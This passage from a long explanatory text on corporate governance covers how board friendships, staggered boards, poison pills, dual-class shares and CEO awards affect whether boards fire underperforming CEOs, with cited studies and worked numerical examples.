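The evidence on dismissal is weaker. In Kim's dissertation, the yearly chance of a CEO's departure was 3.7 percentage points lower at companies whose boards had an independent majority only under the usual test. Poor share returns also raised the chance of departure by less at these companies, but if ties had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. The study covers only 704 company-years. If about 11% of CEOs leave each year, the sample includes fewer than 80 departures,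 counting ordinary retirements, so even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect.

### What happens when a connected director leaves

Companies with many directors tied to the CEO may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with friendship. Fracassi and Tate therefore looked at ties that ended for reasons unrelated to the company's results. Between 2000 and 2007, 101 independent directors in their sample died in office and 866 left at or after the company's mandatory retirement age. Of these 967 directors, 151 had a tie to the CEO.

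Fracassi and Tate measured each company's value by Tobin's Q, the market value of its assets divided by their value in the accounts. In the two years after a company lost a director, this ratio rose by about 7% more if the director was connected to the CEO than if not, a borderline statistically significant result. The difference was about 10% where shareholders had weak legal rights and much smaller where they had strong ones, though this contrast could be due to chance.

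The timing is also imprecise. The value of companies that lost a connected director began to rise in the year before the director died or retired. Fracassi and Tate suggest that a director who later died may already have been too ill to take part. However, 134 of the 151 connected directors retired, and investors who know a director's age can anticipate a mandatory retirement.

Connected directors may also be less willing to block the CEO's plans. Fracassi and Tate found that companies with more connected boards bought other companies more often, and that their bids cost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than the bids of other companies. But *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value* (Lee, 2012) found that companies with connected boards made fewer acquisitions in a large US sample from 2000 to 2010. The two samples cover much the same years, so the disagreement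 probably comes from how the researchers measured ties or chose their comparisons. The evidence from acquisitions is therefore less convincing than the evidence from deaths and retirements.

### French business networks

The clearest evidence that social ties protect CEOs from dismissal comes from France, where a few elite colleges train many of the top business leaders. When Nguyen and Van Appelghem wrote *X, ENA... The power of the network, an obstacle to executive control*, about a third of the CEOs of companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index, had attended one of two schools.

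Nguyen (2012), in *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, used a directory of French executives to find directors who had studied or worked with their CEO. The sample covers the largest listed French companies from 1994 to 2001, with 2,536 half-yearly observations. A connected CEO was just over a third as likely to be fired as an unconnected CEO with the same poor performance, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012).

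A board that knows its CEO well might be right to forgive a bad year. Nguyen tried to account for this by controlling for the CEO's ability and for what connected boards might know, and the difference remained. Companies with closely connected boards were also more likely to underperform others than to outperform them, which is hard to explain if these boards were keeping better CEOs.

Connected CEOs were less likely to be dismissed, and those who were dismissed were more likely to find a new and better job. Only 62% of ousted CEOs found new employment. Nguyen thinks the findings apply to the US and Britain too, but American directors come from a wider range of schools, so the effect there may well be smaller.

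Shared politics may also protect CEOs from dismissal. Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014) used campaign donations to compare the political leanings of CEOs and independent directors at US companies. Companies were less likely to dismiss a poorly performing CEO when the CEO and independent directors had similar leanings.

### Whether CEOs bring in their friends

Social ties could build up on a board by accident or because the CEO prefers familiar people. Fracassi and Tate found that new directors had more existing ties to the CEO at companies with more legal protections for managers. A one-standard-deviation increase in these protections was associated with an 18% increase in ties relative to the average. Hwang and Kim followed 81 new CEOs and found that 25% of directors had social ties to the CEO when the CEO arrived, and 28% did by the third year. That increase is about a third of a seat on a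 ten-seat board, so CEOs seem to recruit friends slowly.

Rules that exclude one kind of tie may lead companies to accept another. In a separate study in Kim's dissertation, directors with social ties to the CEO replaced directors with business or family ties on some audit committees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The companies where this happened then manipulated reported profits more than others did. Across the S&P 1500, Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the CEO, even though boards became more independent by the official definition.

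### Why a friendly board might give better advice

A CEO may speak more openly to directors who are friends. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a CEO may keep information from an independent board. A friendlier board finds it more unpleasant to overrule the CEO, so the CEO can safely admit, for instance, that a planned factory may be too large, and a director who has built factories can help.

This works best if the CEO wants roughly what shareholders want. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, modelled what happens when the CEO wants to invest too much. The best investment is a + p, where a is something the CEO knows and p is something the directors may discover for themselves. If the company invests y, the two sides want to minimise different losses:

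shareholders' loss = (y − a − p)²

CEO's loss = (y − a − p − b)²

Here b is the amount by which the CEO wants to overspend. Each director is either a monitor, who tries to find out a, or an adviser, who tries to find out p, so adding monitors leaves fewer advisers.

Suppose a is demand for the factory's products, which could justify spending anything from $0 to $100 million. New regulations, p, could add anything from $0 to $60 million, and the CEO wants to overspend by $27 million. With a bias this large, neither side can believe what the other reports. If the monitors fail to discover the level of demand, the board has two options:

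- It can decide for itself and assume average demand, for an expected loss of 100²/12, or 833.
- It can let the CEO decide, for an expected loss of 27² + q × 60²/12, or 729 + 300q, where q is the chance that the advisers have learned about the regulations. The second term appears because the CEO will not believe what they say.

Both figures leave out the loss when nobody knows about the regulations, which is the same either way. The board should let the CEO decide if q is below about 0.35. A board with many monitors has few advisers and so a low q, which makes it more likely to leave the decision to the CEO. A CEO who badly wants control may therefore prefer more monitors than shareholders would choose, even though they are more likely to discover the true level of demand and block the overspending.

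Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts the opposite, that CEOs want less monitoring, because an investigation can get the CEO fired. In the model by Baldenius and colleagues, the CEO stands to lose only control over an investment. The argument by Baldenius and colleagues is a reason to value directors who give good advice, but it does not explain why a board should keep a failing CEO.

### When ties help

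Directors who knew a CEO before hiring them may have learned something useful from the tie. Zhu found in *Two Essays on Corporate Governance* that CEOs who already had ties to the board when they were hired made better acquisitions than other CEOs and did not receive larger starting pay packages. These directors had used what they knew about a candidate to choose a CEO, whereas a CEO who recruits a friend to the board is choosing someone who will judge the CEO's own work.

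Ties between directors may also strengthen a board. Zhao (2022), in *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness*, found less excess CEO pay where compensation committee members had more connections with each other, and less profit manipulation where audit committee members did. Directors who know each other may find it easier to raise doubts about the CEO in private. This could help a board like the one in the earlier example, where seven directors wanted the CEO to go but none dared to speak first.

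### Friendship in Delaware law

Delaware's courts ask whether a director could judge a specific matter impartially, so they can consider friendships that the stock exchanges' numerical tests don't cover. An ordinary friendship is rarely enough for them to find that a director lacks independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the state's Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart did not make the directors of her company dependent on her. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the court doubted a director's independence because she and her husband co-owned a private plane with the company's controlling shareholder.

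In March 2025, Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to challenge directors over personal ties when a company makes a deal in which an insider has a personal interest. If the board has found a listed company's director independent under the exchange's rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in any such deal to which the director is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Close friendship can still count as a material relationship, but courts would presume that many of the directors whom Hwang and Kim reclassified as socially tied are disinterested.

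Delaware's SB 21 is in force. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected shareholders' arguments that the law unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's power and cancelled existing claims in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*). The law protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders who follow its approval procedures from damages and from court orders against the deal, according to Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*. Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, see the ruling and the court's recent Tesla decision as part of an effort to protect Delaware's reputation with businesses.

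SB 21 concerns deals with insiders, not a board's decision to keep its CEO, which judges normally leave to the directors. A shareholder who believes directors are protecting a failing CEO who is their friend will therefore usually have to try to vote them off the board.

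## Staggered boards, poison pills and other legal protections

Outside investors can sometimes remove a CEO whom the board wants to keep. They can buy a majority of the company's shares and bring in new management, or they can start a proxy fight, in which they nominate rival candidates for director and ask other shareholders to vote for them.

Companies have several legal defences that slow or block both routes. These defences protect directors from shareholders, but the board can still fire the CEO. They therefore affect dismissals mainly by changing how much directors have to fear from keeping or firing the wrong CEO.

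### How a poison pill stops a purchase

A poison pill lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a steep discount if one shareholder passes a set stake, typically 10% to 20%, without the board's consent. The new shares dilute that shareholder's stake.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a bidder buys 15 million of them for $750 million. The pill then lets every other shareholder buy one new share at $25 for each share they own. If they all do, the company has 185 million shares and an extra $2.1 billion in cash, and each share is worth about $38.50. The bidder now owns 8% of the company instead of 15% and has lost about $172 million to the other shareholders.

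*Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) reports that no bidder has ever deliberately triggered a poison pill to take over a company. The software company Versata triggered Selectica's pill in 2008, but as part of a commercial dispute.

Directors can cancel a pill at any time, so a bidder can get rid of it by replacing them. If shareholders elect the whole board every year, the bidder has to wait until the next annual meeting at most. The wait can be as short as four to six weeks if shareholders can call a special meeting or vote in writing.

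### Two elections to win a staggered board

In a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, come up for election each year. Suppose a board has nine seats and elects three directors each May. A takeover might go as follows:

1. In March, a bidder offers shareholders 50% more than the market price. The directors refuse and adopt a poison pill the same day.
2. In May, the bidder's candidates win all three available seats with 80% of the vote.
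3. The other six directors keep the pill and the CEO. Shareholders cannot remove them before their terms end without proving something like fraud or gross incompetence.
4. In May of the following year, the bidder's candidates win three more seats, which gives them six of the nine.
5. The new majority cancels the pill, the bidder buys the shares, and the board can dismiss the CEO.

A hostile bidder needs 14 months to win control of a staggered board, or 23 if the bid arrives in June, just after an annual meeting. Meanwhile, the managers can look for another buyer or sell the assets the bidder wanted. Daines and colleagues quote a Delaware judge who observed in 2010 that no bidder had ever won control of a staggered board against management's opposition.

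A staggered board and a poison pill are each much weaker alone. If the board isn't staggered, a bidder can replace the directors at one election, and the new directors can cancel the pill. A staggered board without a pill doesn't stop the bidder from buying a majority of the shares before winning any board seats.

Staggered boards also make it harder for activist investors to threaten directors, even if the activists don't want to buy the company. Daines and colleagues cite Shin's finding that a staggered board lowered the likelihood of becoming an activist's target by 13%. Upcoming elections seem to influence directors. Benefits Canada reported a study in which CEO turnover was 23% more sensitive to performance for each year closer the directors were to election. The researchers found similar results when they used the timing of the same directors' elections at other companies, so something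 about the company itself is less likely to explain the pattern.

### Shares that let a founder choose the directors

Dual-class shares give some shareholders more votes per share than others. Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%. That is enough to elect the directors and, if the board isn't staggered, to remove them at any time. If the founder is also the CEO, the board can legally fire them, but they can use their votes to replace the directors.

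Before the rise of Silicon Valley start-ups, mostly media companies had dual-class shares, according to ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures*. Facebook, LinkedIn and Groupon went public with them. Some founders who still run their companies, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, have no special shares. Some companies have a sunset clause, which eventually converts the founder's shares into ordinary ones. Investors generally want this conversion within seven years of the company's listing, but ISS-Corporate found no clause in the S&P 1500 that met this standard. Most clauses in the wider market take effect when the founder leaves management or the board, so they do little to help shareholders who want the founder to leave.

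### Counting the protections

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) counted how many of 24 provisions restricting shareholder rights applied to each of about 1,500 large US companies. The provisions include staggered boards, poison pills, limits on calling shareholder meetings and state laws against takeovers. The count is known as the G-Index, and a high score means weak shareholder rights.

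Gompers and colleagues then calculated what an investor would have earned in the 1990s by buying the tenth of companies with the strongest shareholder rights and betting against the tenth with the weakest. The abnormal return was 8.5% a year. Companies with stronger rights also had higher profits and faster sales growth, and they made fewer acquisitions.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, narrowed the list to six provisions, now known as the E-Index:

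- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- the same requirement for changes to the company's charter
- poison pills
- golden parachutes, which are payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

Companies with more of these six provisions had lower market values and lower abnormal returns between 1990 and 2003. The other eighteen had no such relationship.

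In later work, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found that the gap in returns disappeared in the 2000s, and they concluded that investors had learned to take governance into account. If investors don't realise that weak shareholder rights will hurt profits, they pay too much for the shares and later earn less than they expected. Once they realise it, the shares start out cheaper and earn a normal return, even if the rights are as weak as before. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang also found that companies with weak rights still had lower market values after the gap had gone, which fits this explanation.

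The technology boom may also have widened the gap. Daines and colleagues ended their sample in 1997 partly because valuations at the height of the dot-com bubble may have been related to governance for other reasons. The 8.5% is therefore not a good estimate of what weak shareholder rights cost a company each year.

The indices also treat a poison pill as a fixed feature of a company, but a board can adopt one overnight, even after a bid arrives. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that boards don't need shareholders' approval to do so. Legal scholars therefore describe a company without a pill as having a "shadow" pill.

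Suppose one company has a pill and elects all its directors every year, while another has a staggered board and no pill. An index that counts defences gives each company one point. But a bidder could win control of the first company at its next annual meeting, whereas the second could adopt a pill immediately and hold out for two elections. Companies that already have a pill may also differ from others mainly in having recently feared a bid. Daines and colleagues think most other takeover defences are unimportant, since a bidder has to replace the board to remove the pill anyway, and the new directors can then cancel most of those defences too.

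### Whether staggered boards lower a company's value

Daines and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Bebchuk and Cohen that found a strong negative relationship between staggered boards and Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to accounting value. Faleye (2007), in *Classified boards, firm value, and managerial entrenchment*, also found that companies with staggered boards had lower values, and that their CEO turnover depended less on performance. The turnover finding is consistent with directors tolerating weak CEOs when they are protected from shareholders.

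Cremers, Litov and Sepe came to the opposite conclusion in a study published in 2017. They followed the same companies over time rather than only comparing different companies. They reported in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) that companies tended to gain value after adopting a staggered board and to lose value after removing one.

Reverse causation could produce either result, even if staggered boards had no effect on value. Companies with low share prices have the most reason to fear a takeover, so they may be the most eager to keep their staggered boards. Researchers would then find lower values at companies with staggered boards.

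Suppose a company's Tobin's Q falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.4 over six years because its main product is going out of fashion. After three years, unhappy investors persuade it to drop its staggered board. Its average Q is 1.85 before the change and 1.55 after it, so a researcher tracking the company would link dropping the staggered board to a loss of value. Critics of Cremers and colleagues similarly point out that many large companies dropped their staggered boards in the 2000s, when the Tobin's Q of large companies was already falling.

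Court rulings help with this problem because they can change how well a staggered board works without any decision by the company. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, studied two Delaware rulings from 2010. The first weakened staggered boards at some companies, and the second reversed it within two months. Share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards reduced value, mainly at companies worth more than about $1 billion. Cohen and Wang re-examined the evidence in 2017 and stood by their conclusion, but investors could have been wrong about the long-run effect on value.

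Even the effect on takeovers may be modest. Bates, Becher and Lemmon (2008), in *Board classification and managerial entrenchment*, found that companies with staggered boards were less likely to receive a bid, but that this had only a small effect on their value. When these companies did receive a bid, their shareholders earned about as much as those of other targets and got a larger share of the deal's total gains. This suggests that some directors use the extra time to bargain for a better price.

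### The Massachusetts law of 1990

In March 1990, the British company BTR offered $75 a share for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics. That was 50% above the share price a month earlier. Norton had a poison pill, so BTR also started a proxy fight to replace the directors at the coming annual meeting.

Norton's managers asked the state for help. They and their allies worked with the law firm that had invented the poison pill to propose a law that would impose a staggered board on every company incorporated in Massachusetts. The legislature passed it in an emergency session on 17 April, and the governor signed it the next day. Less than two weeks later, Norton agreed to a higher offer from the French company Saint-Gobain.

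The Massachusetts law gave staggered boards to many companies that had not chosen them. Daines and colleagues studied 57 of these companies and matched each with two others from the same sector. The matched companies were similar in size, age and valuation, but were incorporated in other states and had no staggered board. Before the law, Tobin's Q averaged about 1.6 in both groups. Over the next seven years, it rose by 14.3% at the Massachusetts companies relative to the matched companies. The Massachusetts companies also invested more, produced more patents and became more profitable.

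Daines and colleagues suggest that managers had been avoiding long-term projects because investors might have replaced them before the projects paid off. Most of the gains came from companies that were young or spent heavily on research, especially those that Wall Street analysts followed. Outsiders have a harder time judging such companies' plans, so their managers may benefit most from being left alone.

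The companies did not choose their staggered boards, so their values are unlikely to be the reason they had them. The main risk is that something else raised these companies' values in the 1990s. About half were in information technology, and a good decade for technology in Massachusetts could be mistaken for an effect of the law. To guard against this, Daines and colleagues compared companies within the same sector. They also found no similar rise at Massachusetts companies that had staggered boards or dual-class shares before the law. However, Cremers and colleagues studied the same law and found that value rose on average among Massachusetts companies, but not among those whose boards the law changed.

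Even if the estimate is right, it applies to small, young companies. The average company studied was smaller than about four-fifths of those in the standard governance database. Among the larger companies in that database, Daines and colleagues found that staggered boards were associated with higher values at young companies that outsiders found hard to assess and with lower values at mature ones. Much of the dispute may therefore come from averaging across companies that staggered boards affect differently.

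### When shareholders want to fire the wrong person

Protection from shareholders might also help directors make better decisions about the CEO. In *Governance and CEO Turnover*, Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014) separate two pressures on directors. The first, C, is what a director would lose by firing the CEO, which is greater if the CEO is a friend. The second, S, is what a director would lose by going against shareholders' wishes. Protections such as staggered boards reduce S.

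Let q be the CEO's ability compared with that of an average successor. The board fires the CEO if

q < −C + S, when shareholders want the CEO to go

q < −C − S, when shareholders want the CEO to stay

Suppose C is $20 million a year in profit and S is $10 million. The board then fires any CEO who is more than $30 million worse than a successor and keeps any who is less than $10 million worse. Between those limits, the board follows the shareholders' opinion.

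Shareholder pressure helps if shareholders judge the CEO correctly. They want to replace anyone with a q below zero, so the board fires everyone below −$10 million, whereas a board that ignored them would wait until −$20 million. But if shareholders mistake luck for ability, their pressure can make the board fire an unlucky CEO at −$15 million and keep a lucky one at −$25 million. Firing the unlucky CEO gains the company $15 million a year and keeping the lucky one costs it $25 million, so the company would do better with directors who could ignore the shareholders.

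The two cases lead to different predictions about companies whose directors have more protection from shareholders.

| At companies with more protection | If shareholders judge CEOs correctly | If shareholders mistake luck for ability |
|---|---|---|
| Results before a CEO is fired | Worse | Better |
| Improvement after a firing | Larger | Larger |
| Later results of CEOs the board keeps | Worse | Better |

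Fisman and colleagues tested these predictions on S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2007. Their main measure of protection was the G-Index, which counts how many of 24 provisions a company has. If a company had 2.7 more provisions, a difference of one standard deviation, its profits as a share of assets changed about 0.3 percentage points more favourably before a firing and improved about 0.3 points more afterwards. Both results fit the idea that shareholders mistake luck for ability.

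The evidence on CEOs who kept their jobs is weaker. Fisman and colleagues looked at the third of them who had seemed most likely to be fired, given their results and tenure. In this group, profits later improved slightly more at companies with a higher G-Index. But when protection was measured by the E-Index, more of it was associated with worse results overall, and the estimates for the CEOs most at risk add up to nearly zero. By that measure, protected boards' decisions about these CEOs were no worse than other boards' decisions, but not clearly better.

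The study also counted most departures before 60 as firings, as Coles and colleagues did. If more CEOs of protected companies left by choice, those counted as fired would have had better results for that reason alone. Fisman and colleagues accept that weak shareholder rights probably harm companies on average. They argue only that the rights may affect different decisions differently.

In the same data, these protections seem to have little effect on how often CEOs are fired. Across all CEOs, the G-Index had no statistically significant relationship with the chance of being fired. Among CEOs in their first five years, each extra provision was associated with about 4% lower odds of being fired, a borderline significant result. Longer-serving CEOs showed no such difference.

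### How common the protections are

Large companies have mostly given up staggered boards, but smaller ones have not. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the use of staggered boards at nearly all listed US companies from 1991 to 2020.

| Companies | Staggered boards in the early 1990s | Staggered boards in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 60% | 12% |
| S&P 1500 | 58% | 31% |
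| Outside the S&P 1500 | 42% | 52% |

Young companies increasingly start with a staggered board and drop it later. Between 2011 and 2020, 73% of the youngest companies had one, compared with 33% of the most mature. Guernsey and colleagues found that in the 1990s and 2000s, staggered boards were associated with higher values at newly listed companies and lower values at older ones. This pattern disappeared in the 2010s, perhaps because the companies that staggered boards hurt most became more likely to drop them.

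Shareholders still oppose these protections. In 2026, proposals to end staggered boards won 82.7% of the vote on average, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). Proposals to end supermajority requirements won 56.4%. Majorities also backed a proposal on special meetings at HubSpot and one on written consent at Wyndham Hotels & Resorts. These two procedures can let shareholders replace directors between annual meetings. Shareholders at eight companies voted on ending dual-class shares. These proposals were popular with public shareholders, but a founder with most of the votes can defeat them alone.

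Any board can adopt a poison pill, so the number of companies that have one at a given moment matters little. Dual-class shares give a founder the strongest protection but are relatively rare. Since 88% of S&P 500 companies had no staggered board by 2020, staggered boards cannot be the main reason the largest companies seldom fire their CEOs.

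## Awards, fame and looser oversight

A CEO admired by investors, staff and journalists may be hard to remove even if the company has no staggered board or special shares. Researchers have mostly studied fame through awards from business magazines. An award has a date, so they can compare what happened before and after it.

### How praise could change what directors do

Directors see little of the CEO at work. They may therefore look for outside signals of ability, as Schepker argues in *The Role of Executive Capital and the Market for Alternative Candidates*. An award can raise directors' estimate of the CEO's ability, which in the bargaining model makes an investigation less worthwhile. Whether the board should react this way depends on what the judges know. If a magazine just honours the CEO with last year's best profits, directors who raise their estimate are counting profits they have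 already seen a second time. But judges who compete with the CEO or analyse the industry may know something the directors don't.

Praise for a CEO may also make it riskier for a director to object. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reported that dismissing a CEO can damage a director's reputation. The risk is presumably greater when the CEO is famous, because more people will notice and ask for an explanation.

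A famous CEO is also likely to receive more offers from other companies. Suppose the invented company would lose $50 million if its CEO left, but no other company wants to hire her. Her threat to leave is not very believable. If an award brings her a good offer, the threat becomes credible, and the directors may give her more money or freedom to persuade her to stay.

Finally, a celebrated CEO has admirers inside the company. Employees' opinions of a CEO are likely to influence the board's decision on whether to dismiss them, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study describes how employee opinion impacts CEO dismissal*. Other senior managers, whom the board relies on for much of its information, may also gain financially from the CEO's fame. *The Impact of CEO Status Diffusion on the Economic Outcomes of Other Senior Managers* (Graffin, Wade and colleagues, 2008) found that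 they earned more when they worked for a high-status CEO.

Fame could also work against a CEO. In *The Burden of Celebrity*, Wade, Porac and colleagues (2006) argue that a CEO who has taken credit for good results will find it harder to blame the economy for bad ones.

These arguments lead to three separate claims: that award winners later do worse, that boards watch them less, and that they are harder to fire. Researchers can test the claim about performance directly because companies publish their results and CEO pay. Dismissals are harder to identify, and outsiders can rarely observe how closely directors watch a CEO.

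### Financial World's medals

From 1975 to 1996, the magazine Financial World ran an annual CEO of the Year contest. It surveyed more than 1,000 CEOs and business analysts, who judged candidates on their companies' financial results and market position, their management teams, and their contribution to the industry or the country. The top three in each industry won bronze medals. Ten to twelve of the bronze medallists then received silver, and one received gold.

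Wade and colleagues studied the medals that CEOs of 278 large US companies won between 1992 and 1996. In the three days starting with the announcement, the companies' abnormal returns averaged between 0.47% and 0.64%, depending on the method, so investors seem to have thought the medals were good news. For a company worth $20 billion, returns of that size are a gain of roughly $90 million to $130 million.

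Boards also paid medal winners more. Winning a medal raised a CEO's pay that year by about 10%, after allowing for the company's size and results, and each medal from the previous five years added almost another 5%. But the effect of earlier medals depended on the company's return on equity, which is its profit as a share of shareholders' capital. Past winners earned more than other CEOs with similar results when the company made a profit, but less when it made a loss. Losses occurred in only about 11% of cases, so past winners usually earned more.

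A board that pays a past award winner less than an unknown CEO after the same loss is still responding to results. But Wade and colleagues could not tell whether boards held winners to a higher standard or confident winners had agreed to contracts with tougher targets.

### Why a great year is hard to repeat

Journalists give awards to CEOs who have just done very well, and very good results are usually partly due to luck. Because of regression to the mean, their next results tend to be closer to average, even if nothing about the CEO or the board has changed.

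Suppose 100 CEOs run similar companies. With average luck, half would beat the group's average profitability by 2 percentage points, and half would fall short by 2 points. Each year, luck adds or subtracts 6 points, with equal chances. In the first year, 25 CEOs are both able and lucky, so they beat the average by 8 points, and a magazine gives awards to ten of them. The next year, about five of the ten are lucky and five are unlucky, so the winners beat the group by only 2 points on average. Their results have dropped by 6 points, although they are as able and hard-working as before.

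Share returns should fall back further than profits, because a successful company's share price already reflects what investors expect from its CEO.

The way researchers define a normal return can therefore change the result. Wade and colleagues measured returns from the third day after the announcement to the 240th. When they subtracted the return of the S&P 500, the winners' companies did 2.4% better than the index, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they instead predicted each company's return from its record before the award, the same companies did 8.2% worse than predicted. Both results use the same share prices, so the predictions must have put the companies about 10.6 percentage points ahead of the index. The companies fell short of their excellent earlier returns without trailing the market.

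Wade and colleagues also compared each company's yearly returns with its returns in other years. Returns were 8.3 percentage points lower in a year when the CEO won a medal, and 11.2 points lower after adjusting for the previous year's return. They concluded that regression to the mean could not explain the drop. That conclusion may be too strong, since judges could be rewarding several good years and the calculation adjusts for only one. The medals had no measurable effect on return on equity.

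### Comparing winners with CEOs who could have won

A better test compares each winner with a similar CEO who won nothing. Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, did this with prestigious awards from the business press. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the method, which works as follows:

1. Use a logit regression to estimate each CEO's chance of winning an award from the characteristics of the CEO and the company.
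2. Match each winner with a CEO who had almost the same estimated chance but did not win.
3. Compare what happens to the two groups afterwards.

In the example, this would mean comparing the ten winners with the other 15 able and lucky CEOs. Both groups would fall from 8 points to 2, so the difference between them would be zero. If the winners had instead fallen to −1, regression to the mean would explain only 6 points of their 9-point drop.

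Malmendier and Tate found that after the award, winners' companies had lower share returns and profits than those of matched CEOs who had not won. The winners' pay still rose, both in absolute terms and relative to that of other executives at the same company. Graffin and colleagues found that those other executives also earned more. Both findings can hold if the CEO's pay rose faster. Winners also took more seats on other companies' boards and were more likely to write books.

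Award winners also did more earnings management, using leeway in accounting rules to make profits look better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* quotes Malmendier and Tate's finding that this became rapidly more frequent as a CEO won more awards. The winners' results may therefore have worsened more than their reported profits showed.

Matching corrects for regression to the mean only if the researchers measured whatever made the winners' results temporary. Suppose the magazine chose its ten winners because their companies' products were in fashion. When the fashion passed, the winners would fall behind the other 15 able and lucky CEOs even if the award had changed nothing. Malmendier acknowledged to MIT Sloan Management Review that journalists might be good at choosing people who are about to underperform.

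The harm was concentrated at companies with weak governance, which is some evidence that the awards themselves contributed to it. If winners did worse only because a fashion had passed, well-governed companies should have suffered about as much. Stronger boards or shareholders may have stopped CEOs from using their new status for their own benefit.

But Malmendier and Tate measured what CEOs did and earned, not how closely directors watched them. A winner who joins three other boards may have a board that no longer objects, or may just be getting more invitations. Praise could also make CEOs overconfident without changing the board. Wade and colleagues cite Hayward and Hambrick's finding that CEOs recently praised in the media overpaid more for acquisitions and lost their shareholders more money on them. Less monitoring is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for what happened after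 the awards.

### How rivals respond

Award winners could also fall behind because their competitors improve. Ammann, Horsch and Oesch (2016), in *Competing with Superstars*, found that competitors' share prices did well after a CEO won a major media award. The competitors took more risks, innovated more and had better operating results. The share price effect was stronger for competitors near the winner and for those whose CEOs had not won an award or were not entrenched. An earlier version, *Shining Brighter Than The Stars* (2013), compared the winners' competitors with competitors of similar CEOs who had not won.

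This could affect Malmendier and Tate's comparison. Suppose an award has no effect on the winner's company but spurs a rival to raise its profitability by 3 percentage points. If the rival's CEO is the winner's match, the winner's company will appear to have lost 3 points. Any such matches would make the awards look more harmful to the winners' shareholders than they were. Ammann and colleagues think the gains at competitors may make awards beneficial overall.

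In *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017) found that CEOs bought more companies after a competing CEO won an award, and that these acquisitions earned lower returns for shareholders. They suggest that the CEOs wanted recognition for themselves.

*Getting a sunburn from reflected glory* examined 857 listed US companies from 2006 to 2015 and found that boards were more likely to dismiss a CEO who had not won an award when competitors' CEOs had. The effect was stronger when the company's earnings were disappointing and when the directors were more liberal, and weaker when the directors resembled the CEO. A more recent paper, *How Boards Use Competitor CEO Awards to Interpret Firm Performance* (2026), proposes that competitors' awards change how much weight boards give to their own company's financial results.

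### Whether fame makes a CEO harder to fire

If a competitor's award makes a board less patient, an award for its own CEO might make it more patient. The study of 857 companies does not test this, because it examines dismissals of CEOs who had not won one.

A study of US companies between 1992 and 2002 provides more direct evidence. It found that CEOs clearly gained power and job security after winning a prestigious award, but it found no such increase in overconfidence. The winners' companies also produced more patents than the companies of similar CEOs who had not won, and their patents were cited more often. Secure CEOs may be more willing to invest in long-term research, as Daines and colleagues suggested about staggered boards. Some of the job security that follows an award may therefore benefit shareholders.

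A board may not forgive a celebrated CEO's failures, even if the CEO's job is generally more secure. Hennig, Firk and colleagues, in *The Price of Prominence*, studied more than 4,000 CEOs of S&P 1500 companies and ran an experiment with invented cases. They found that more extraverted CEOs may face a greater risk of dismissal when performance declines. Extraversion is not the same as fame, but boards may hold a prominent CEO more responsible for results. The lower pay of past medal winners after a loss fits this explanation.

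A simple calculation illustrates how an award could protect a CEO after an ordinary bad year but not after a terrible one. Let m be the CEO's perceived ability before the year's results, x the result, and w the weight the board gives it:

new estimate = m + w(x − m)

Suppose the award raises m from 0 to 1 and convinces directors that the company's results depend heavily on the CEO, which raises w from 0.3 to 0.6.

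| Year's result (x) | New estimate without an award | New estimate with an award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| −1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| −2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Suppose a change of CEO is so disruptive that the board fires a CEO only when its estimate falls below −0.7. After a result of −2, the board fires the award winner and keeps the unknown CEO. If the award had raised only m, the board's new estimate of the winner would have been 0.1, and it would have kept both.

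## What firms lose when a CEO suddenly dies or falls ill

A CEO's bargaining power depends on what the company would lose by changing CEO, and ordinary departures are a poor guide to that loss. Boards tend to fire CEOs when the company is already in trouble, and a new CEO often brings a new strategy, so nobody can tell how much of the company's later performance is due to the change of CEO itself. Investors also often expect a retirement, in which case the share price has moved before it is announced.

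Boards don't choose when a CEO dies in a car crash or of a heart attack, but the death could still be related to the company's results if stress contributed to it. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, therefore excluded ten suicides and checked the other companies' share returns, finding no sign of poor returns in the two years before a sudden death.

### Turning a share price into a loss

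An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the market would explain. For a CEO's death, it works as follows:

1. The researcher uses past returns to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market. The estimation period stops well before the death, so that the event cannot affect it.
2. The estimate gives an expected return for each day around the death.
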